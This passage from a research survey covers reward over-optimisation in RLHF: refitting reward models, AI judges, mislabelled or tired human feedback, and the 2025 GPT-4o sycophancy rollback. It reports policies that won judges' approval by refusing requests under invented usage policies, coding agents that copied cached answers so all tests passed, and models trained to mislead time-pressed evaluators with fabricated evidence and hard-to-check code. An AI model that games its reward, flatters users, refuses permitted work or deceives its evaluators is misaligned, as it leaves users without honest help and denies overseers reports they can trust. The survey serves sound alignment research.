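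The weights also hardly differed from one another. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so a pair with a raw weight of 485 million counted only about 0.2% more than a pair with a weight of 1. Refitting with these weights is very close to refitting with equal weights. The gain may come simply from replacing the reward model, because a second model fitted to the same labels may not share every error that the policy has learned to exploit. A run with equal weights would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

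Refitting every 25,000 or 50,000 answers produced worse policies than refitting every 100,000. Each refit also reset the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, and its predictions were poor for roughly the next 20,000 answers. A correction can therefore set training back even when the labels are free.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that takes labels from the policy. It samples ten answers to a prompt, and if at least four agree in meaning, it labels one of the agreeing answers as better than an answer outside that group. This did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests. Agreement among a policy's answers shows what the policy tends to write, which may not be what people prefer.

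### AI judges that train along with the policy

An AI judge at least compares the answers on their merits. Lambert puts the price of a preference label at about $1 or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI. At the AI price, 10,000 comparisons cost under $100, while the contract-based estimate for the same number of human comparisons was $83,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue.

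Some developers have the model they are training judge its own answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a self-rewarding procedure in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them, and trains on the resulting preferences. The next round repeats this with the new model, on the assumption that it has become better at both judging and writing answers.

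That assumption holds only in part. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) covers a variant of self-rewarding in which the model also grades its own judgements. This variant agreed better with GPT-4 and human evaluators than plain self-rewarding did, but the gains slowed in later rounds. *DRACO* (2026) gave the judging tasks from a training run to the policy's previous checkpoint and compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4. The checkpoint did well at only one of three kinds of judging.

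Updating a separate judge has given better results. *J-Zero* (2026) trains three models together, one to set tasks, one to answer them and one to judge the answers, with no human labels during training. The answering model kept improving while the judge was also training, but when the researchers froze the judge, progress stopped once its scores no longer separated good answers from bad. The judge started from an existing reward model, though, so the system didn't have to learn a standard of quality from scratch.

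AI judges, like reward models fitted to human labels, benefit from fresh outputs. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that a judge improved more when it trained on the current policy's answers than on the original policy's, which could make it worse. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tested when to switch between training the policy and training the rubric. Its method decides based on the reward signal. Replacing this rule with random alternation lowered the policy's average score to 71.4, and fixed alternation lowered it to 71.3. The similar scores suggest that regular spacing has no particular merit here.

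### High scores for invented refusals

The policy can also learn to mislead the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores, then used those judges to train the policies, keeping the judges fixed.

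Policies trained with judges that gave a score immediately over-optimised in the usual way, while those trained with judges that reasoned first earned very high scores from the gold judge as well. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to refuse a request by citing a usage policy invented to fit it, and then to add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate.

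The trick also worked on other judges. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The gold judge's instructions already included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores, because such outputs had appeared in preliminary runs.

A serious problem for correction by AI judges is that the judge may reward the fault. gpt-oss-120b rated the invented refusals as excellent, so refitting the small judges to its fresh verdicts would not have corrected them. Anyone who asked for a poem and read the reply would have noticed the fault at once. Gold-model experiments in general have a similar limit, since a high gold score may mean that the policy has over-optimised against the gold model.

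Testing the judges in advance would not have revealed much, because after training the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, yet produced very different policies. The reasoning judges also needed access to the gold judge's reasoning during training. This may be why they did so much better by the gold score here than in Raychev and colleagues' story experiments, where judges that reasoned first usually produced worse policies.

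An outside AI supervisor can still be better than none. *ANCHOR* (2026) added an outside AI supervisor to two systems whose models train on tasks they set themselves. The supervised versions did better than the unsupervised ones on more than half of the coding and mathematics measures, and were clearly safer. Supervision reduced the loss of safety that such training causes, but didn't eliminate it.

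### Adding a small share of human labels

*SAIL* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether some human data is still necessary. In its experiment, a model generates images, labels its own preference pairs and trains on them over several rounds. Without human preference data, performance fell sharply in the second round. Images made from different random seeds began to look alike, reward scores rose above 90%, and the model became less accurate at telling good images from bad. Mixing in existing human comparisons kept training stable. Those comparisons did not cover the latest images, so they preserved the old standard but could not show what people thought of new kinds of image.

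For text, *RLTHF* (2025) measured how much accuracy improves when GPT-4o labels a whole dataset and people then label a small, selected part of it. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the data. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. If 6% were enough in a round of 10,000 comparisons, the round would cost about $5,100 instead of $83,000. But the accuracy figures are for test comparisons from existing datasets, and a policy in training might need a larger share of human labels because its answers keep changing.

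In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people carefully label a small set of data, and AI models use those human preferences as a guide to label much more. The next labels go to cases similar to those where the reward model made mistakes or had low confidence.

Human experts can also act as referees, as in *VeriFine* (2026), which deals with models that reason about driving. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), an AI agent revises the judge's rubric whenever the model being trained stops improving, and asks experts to settle disagreements. After the revisions, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings was 0.85, up from 0.55. With the same training budget, the model's reasoning score rose from 68.05 to 83.13. A second judge, which stayed fixed, tracked the model's progress by comparing its reasoning with expert-verified references. This is a sensible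 precaution, although the fixed judge had itself learned from scores by Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

### Checking whether the judge has changed

When an AI judge's scores fall, either the policy has become worse or the judge has changed, for example because the developer updated it. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the judge scores again at intervals. Because the items and labels are fixed, only a change in the judge can change its scores on them. People label the items only once, so frequent checks require no further human labelling.

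But an anchor set can't show whether the judge scores the policy's newest outputs correctly. If the set contains no invented refusals, the judge could score every old item exactly as before and still give full marks to an invented refusal. This is covariate shift again, and the developer needs new human labels to detect it.

High agreement with human labels on a few examples can also be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software directories until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

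Asking the same judge again doesn't help much. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly revises itself to make better explainer videos. In three repeats, one judge preferred the revised version on all eight topics every time, but the versions' average rubric scores barely differed. On topics where several judges disagreed, a human viewer sided with the minority. The paper concludes that a learned judge is a useful "advisor" but a poor "oracle".

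### Test results as labels

Reddy M and Karmakar used programs' test results, which don't depend on how convincing a program looks, to correct a reward model during reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs for problems from MBPP, a public collection of 974 tasks with unit tests. In each of 400 training steps, the model wrote groups of eight programs for a problem, and training reinforced the ones that scored above their group's average.

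The reward model was deliberately simple. It predicted test results from surface features of the code and its syntax, and its first fit used 1,600 programs from the starting model that the researchers had run. They compared four versions of the reward:

| Source of the reward | Final proxy score | Best executed reward | Final executed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
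| Refitted to an AI judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

The true score here is the executed reward, which comes from running each program's tests. The researchers recorded it in all four runs but trained on it directly only in the last. In the two runs with refitting, they refitted the reward model every 25 steps, using labels on 10% of the programs written since the previous refit. The AI judge scored the programs without running them.

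With the frozen reward model, the policy ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens that scored well and almost never worked. When the reward model was refitted to test results, the policy's programs stayed at about 44 tokens. Correcting the reward model with the AI judge's labels closed 57% of the gap between the frozen model and full testing, and correcting it with test results closed 84%. The judge's fresh labels therefore helped a great deal, even though they were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is a perfect program.

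Even the policy trained on every test result finished at 0.460, well below its best of 0.687. Its reward was correct throughout, so some of the decline in the other runs probably has causes other than over-optimisation. The best score also overstates the policy's performance, because it is the highest of many noisy averages. Neither effect can explain the frozen model's 90% fall.

This is a small proof of concept. Reddy M and Karmakar used one random seed for each version, four runs in all, and ran everything on a single consumer computer. The labels came from tests rather than people. The weak reward model made over-optimisation easy to see, and a stronger one might have needed correcting less often. In the paper's best-of-n experiments on artificial programs, a stronger learned verifier kept choosing better programs as the number of candidates rose to 4,096, while a weaker one's choices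 stopped improving.

### The drift alarm that failed

Reddy M and Karmakar also wanted a way to tell when to correct more often. At each refit, they measured the average absolute difference between the reward model's predictions and the new test results. If this drift passed a threshold, their proposed procedure would give the proxy less weight and test more programs.

The standard for the alarm, set before the experiment, was a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between the drift and the gap between the proxy score and the executed reward. Over the 15 refits, the correlation was 0.06, so the alarm failed. The corrections still worked, because they followed a fixed schedule and didn't depend on the alarm.

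Fifteen points are too few to show that the alarm is useless, since a rough 95% interval around 0.06 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. One possible weakness is that drift ignores the direction of errors. If the reward model overrates half of the programs by 0.3 and underrates the other half by 0.3, drift is 0.3, but the average proxy score is exactly right. A developer who already runs tests on 10% of programs could instead watch the average test result, which is the true score, and react when it falls. Ye and Benton's trigger works this way but uses an expert model's scores, which made each check expensive.

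### Combining test results with an AI judge

Test results can also make an AI judge's scores more accurate. In a separate experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar ran eight rounds of selection on 40 programming problems, and the judge's scores for the programs it chose were off by 0.35 on average. The error rose to 0.40 when they put a list of the judge's past mistakes in its prompt. It fell to 0.15 when they instead trained a small model on the test results, using the judge's score and features of the code as inputs. The chosen programs were no better, however, because the judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of the 40 problems.

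It is less clear which programs to test. On artificial programming tasks, testing the 300 programs the verifier scored highest improved it more than testing 3,000 random ones. On real Python code, with 720 tests each, random programs worked slightly better. Reddy M and Karmakar ruled out two explanations for the difference and consider it an open problem. For now, including some random programs in each batch is a reasonable precaution, although in their test a half-and-half mixture did no better than only the highest-scoring programs.

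### Tasks with and without a measurable outcome

A measured outcome can replace human labels during training if it is quick, cheap and hard to fake. Few tasks meet all three conditions, and even those leave something for people to judge:

| Task | Outcome to measure | What people still need to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker accepts it | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
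| Programming | Tests pass, or the program runs faster | Readability, and cases the tests leave out |
| Forecasting | The event happens or doesn't | Which questions are worth asking |
| Laboratory science | An experiment succeeds | Whether the result matters, and whether to run the experiment at all |
| Summaries, advice and stories | None that settles quality | Nearly everything |

Many outcomes arrive too late to be used as corrections. A forecast that takes six months to resolve can't correct a training run that lasts a week. Reddy M and Karmakar propose training on records up to a certain date and scoring predictions against later events that are already known. The developer then has to make sure the model hasn't seen those events, which is difficult with a language model trained on recent text. Nobody yet has a reliable way to turn a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into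 something a program can check.

Policies can also cheat on measured outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes coding agents that found cached answers in their working folders and copied them. Runs with copied answers scored 100% on all six sets of tests, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs. More frequent testing would not have exposed the copying, because every test passed. The developer has to protect the tests and the machine that runs them.

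Most requests to a chatbot mix tasks that software can check with tasks that it cannot. If a user asks for a bug fix and an explanation, tests can score the fix but not the explanation. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation drives down whatever the proxy omits, even if the proxy measures everything else accurately. So a developer who trains only on test results should expect the explanations to get worse, and still needs people to read some of them.

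## When the human judgement is wrong, misled or tired

Human correction depends on people recognising a good answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger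 and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the pre-launch tests measured. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, and later described this as the wrong call.

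The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

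In that account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more influence, offer some users an early trial version, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good. OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the clicks, so how much they contributed to the problem is the company's own estimate.

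### Why more frequent feedback would not have helped

The A/B test was already a fresh human judgement of the current policy. If OpenAI had used the same users' approval to correct the model, the correction would have favoured flattery.

Suppose a flattering answer has a true score 0.5 below a candid one, but users add 1 point because it agrees with them (these numbers are invented). Users then rate the flattering answer 0.5 higher, and under the Bradley–Terry formula they choose it 62% of the time. A developer can estimate that percentage to within about 3 points with 1,000 labels and 0.3 points with 100,000, but the extra labels don't remove the users' bias towards agreement.

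Training then amplifies users' preference for flattery. If the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers and β is 0.1, the exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so the trained policy flatters in 94% of its answers. Collecting new labels every week doesn't change the policy, because users still choose flattery 62% of the time. If the flattery became heavy enough to annoy users, training on their clicks would eventually reduce it, but only to the level they enjoy.

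*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this problem in theory and defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief implied by the user's prompt. Light optimisation increases such agreement if the starting model's agreeing answers tend to get higher proxy scores than its other answers, and reduces it if they tend to get lower ones. Paid labellers may also favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

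### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators more for correct judgements, unlike ChatGPT users, who click casually and gain nothing by being right. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks where the right answer is known. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In APPS, the model writes a program, which is correct if it passes all the unit tests for that problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

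They trained one question-answering policy against a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

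The 35 evaluators for question-answering, all experienced readers, had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it. They judged outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether a model had been through RLHF:

| Policy | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
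|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

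An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, which would be wrong half the time. Asking more people would not help at that rate. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a majority vote of five would be wrong 66% of the time.

The evaluators were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). The trained question-answering policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness directly, the policies improved and misled evaluators far less often.

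Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF would do this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to major bugs. In the question-answering runs, the reward models never received the passage, and the policy received too little of it to work out most answers, so persuasion was nearly the only way to raise its score. They reran the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning first. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the over-optimisation disappeared. Wen's team replied that they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to read it.

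The critique doesn't overturn the results from human evaluators, because its new runs didn't involve any. People with a few minutes did approve more wrong answers after this training. But the effect should be smaller, and perhaps absent, when the reward model has access to the evidence. The programming result is less settled, since Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment.

### Choices that people don't notice changing

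Labels can be unreliable even when nothing is misleading the labeller. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between two chatbot answers in each trial. In a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some defended their supposed choice with details found only in the rejected answer.

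This suggests that many of the choices rested on slight preferences. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since the first choice was still the person's own. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time, whereas Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed with each other 63% of the time.

Wu also flipped labels in that dataset at random and retrained reward models on the result. For a model with 86 million parameters, flipping about 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap for a model with 2 billion parameters took about 33%. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss a bad batch of labels.

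Labelling errors did the most harm on pairs with close scores. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Later rounds of correction contain more of these close pairs, as Meta found with Llama 2, so careless labelling probably does more harm in a late round than in an early one.

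### When more review makes things worse

More frequent correction also puts more requests to the same people. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), the requests come from a coding agent, an AI system that runs commands and edits files. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at request number ℓ is

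r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions, of which 83 needed approval or blocking:

| Capacity (C) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
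|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard lets some dangerous actions through when it sends too few to the reviewer, but when it sends too many, harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. In the formula, a request affects only those that come after it, so a reviewer who saw the riskiest actions first would lose nothing by continuing. An agent at work usually can't wait for its actions to be sorted, but a developer with a batch of comparisons could put the most important ones at the start of each session.

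These results come from a model rather than a study of people. Turan assumed that reliability falls with load, and the harm from excessive review follows from that assumption. The modelled reviewer also starts out perfect, which no person does. A developer therefore can't use the 64% and 72% to estimate how many labels a real person can give in a day.

Preference labels can show the same effect, because developers usually give tired and fresh labels equal weight. Suppose 100 fresh labels favour the better of two kinds of answer 75% of the time, and another 100 from tired labellers favour it 55% of the time. With the fresh labels alone, the better kind gets 25 more votes than an even split, or 5.8 standard deviations. Adding the tired labels doubles the labelling cost and makes the result less certain. The better kind now gets 30 more votes than an even split, but random variation has also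 grown, so its lead falls to 4.5 standard deviations.

### Measured fatigue and loss of skill

Studies of real labellers support the idea that fatigue makes labelling worse, but they do not show how much a person can label before quality drops. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites crowdsourcing research in which performance fell with longer sessions and repetition. It also cites a project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá texts in which agreement between annotators declined from batch to batch, although the cause was not investigated.

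*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) is closer to RLHF because its annotators compared pairs of outputs. Their quality score fell by 0.08 an hour with a simple choice between two answers, 0.06 with a five-point scale, and 0.03 with the paper's own method, which is designed to record hesitation as well as preference. Each method had five annotators, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

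Random mistakes by tired labellers average out if there are enough labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people working under the same stressful conditions may instead err in the same direction, perhaps by favouring answers that offer quick, strong emotional validation. Averaging would not remove this bias, and the usual quality check, agreement between labellers, would not reveal it. The two researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not yet measured it.

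Supervising AI systems for long periods may also erode the skills that supervision requires, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. If developers then train on the approvals of tired supervisors, they reward outputs that are easy to approve.

Some evidence for lost skill comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, before and after their clinics introduced AI that detects polyps during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 procedures over two three-month periods and was not randomised, so a change in patients or the time of year may account for some of the drop. Finding polyps is also a very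 different task from comparing chatbot answers.

### More time and more expertise

The simplest response is to give people more time. Reading a QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes, but Wen and colleagues allowed only three. They paid $3 for each correct judgement, or $60 an hour. At that rate, 15 minutes of reading and three of judging would cost $18, and five independent readers would cost $90 per answer. Wen and colleagues consider untimed experts too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation, though they did not test how much a longer limit would have helped.

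Careful labels help only if the reward model can use them. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgements people made without a time limit, yet the policy trained with it produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors. Chandna and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's lack of access to the passage, which kept it from learning what careful readers had checked.

Experts cost more per hour but may notice problems that users miss. On the earlier assumptions, an expert comparison costs $25, about three times the contract-based estimate for an ordinary one. The best evidence that experts are worth the extra money is that OpenAI's testers were uneasy about an update that users liked. But this is one incident, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Wen's programmers were experienced, and 90% of them still made more errors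 on the trained policy's output.

### Help from another model

To help a person judge an answer, a second model can write test cases, criticise the answer, split the task into parts or debate another model. Wen and colleagues point out that most research has not tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, so it is a plausible remedy with little direct evidence that it works.

Writing tests is the kind of help that best fits the programming result. People in the pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained policy's wrong programs often passed such tests. A model could cheaply propose dozens of harder ones, but someone would have to confirm the expected results. Critiques are also cheap to generate, but people have to read them. If reading one adds a minute to a two-minute comparison, the labour cost rises by half.

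The helper may also repeat the person's opinion. In another of Wu's experiments, language models chose between two answers, and the experimenter then explicitly pressured them to change their minds. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. People who see an AI's verdict first also tend to adopt it, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's. The model should also write its critique without being told that view. Even then, the model may share the policy's faults, as did the AI judges that praised invented refusals.

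### Independent audits of a sample

A developer who can't afford careful judgement for every label can audit a random sample. A second group re-examines the sample with more time and without seeing the first verdicts. Suppose the auditors can establish the right answer, and they check 200 programs from before training and 200 from after. The rise in evaluators' error rate that Wen and colleagues measured, from 31.3% to 45.7%, would be three times the standard error of the difference. At $25 per item, each audit of 200 programs would cost $5,000, or 6% of the contract-based estimate for a round of 10,000 comparisons.

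This calculation shows that a small audit could detect the problem, but there is no comparable evidence on how much audits improve the policies developers then train. An audit could also help detect flipped labels. The statistical tests that detected them in Wu's work needed either several reward models or a set of labels known to be clean, and an audited sample could serve as the clean set.

A cheaper check is to plant items with known answers, as Scale AI did to screen its freelancers. Planting them in 2% of a 10,000-comparison round would cost about $1,700 in labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists this among the standard methods, along with retraining annotators and filtering out poor labels, but notes that preferences often have no correct answer. Developers therefore tend to plant easy items. For one of its tasks, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) chose test questions on which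 at least 13 of 15 annotators had agreed. Such questions catch people who have stopped paying attention, but they don't measure how well anyone judges a close pair.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in an AI system's output and giving a break, a different task or more training to people who miss them. They also want overseers to have no stake in approving the output. For an audit of labels, that means choosing auditors who gain nothing from a launch and work under different conditions from the original labellers, since people under the same pressure may share the same bias. Auditors can enjoy flattery too, so they also need specific questions to answer, such as whether the response agrees with something false the user said.
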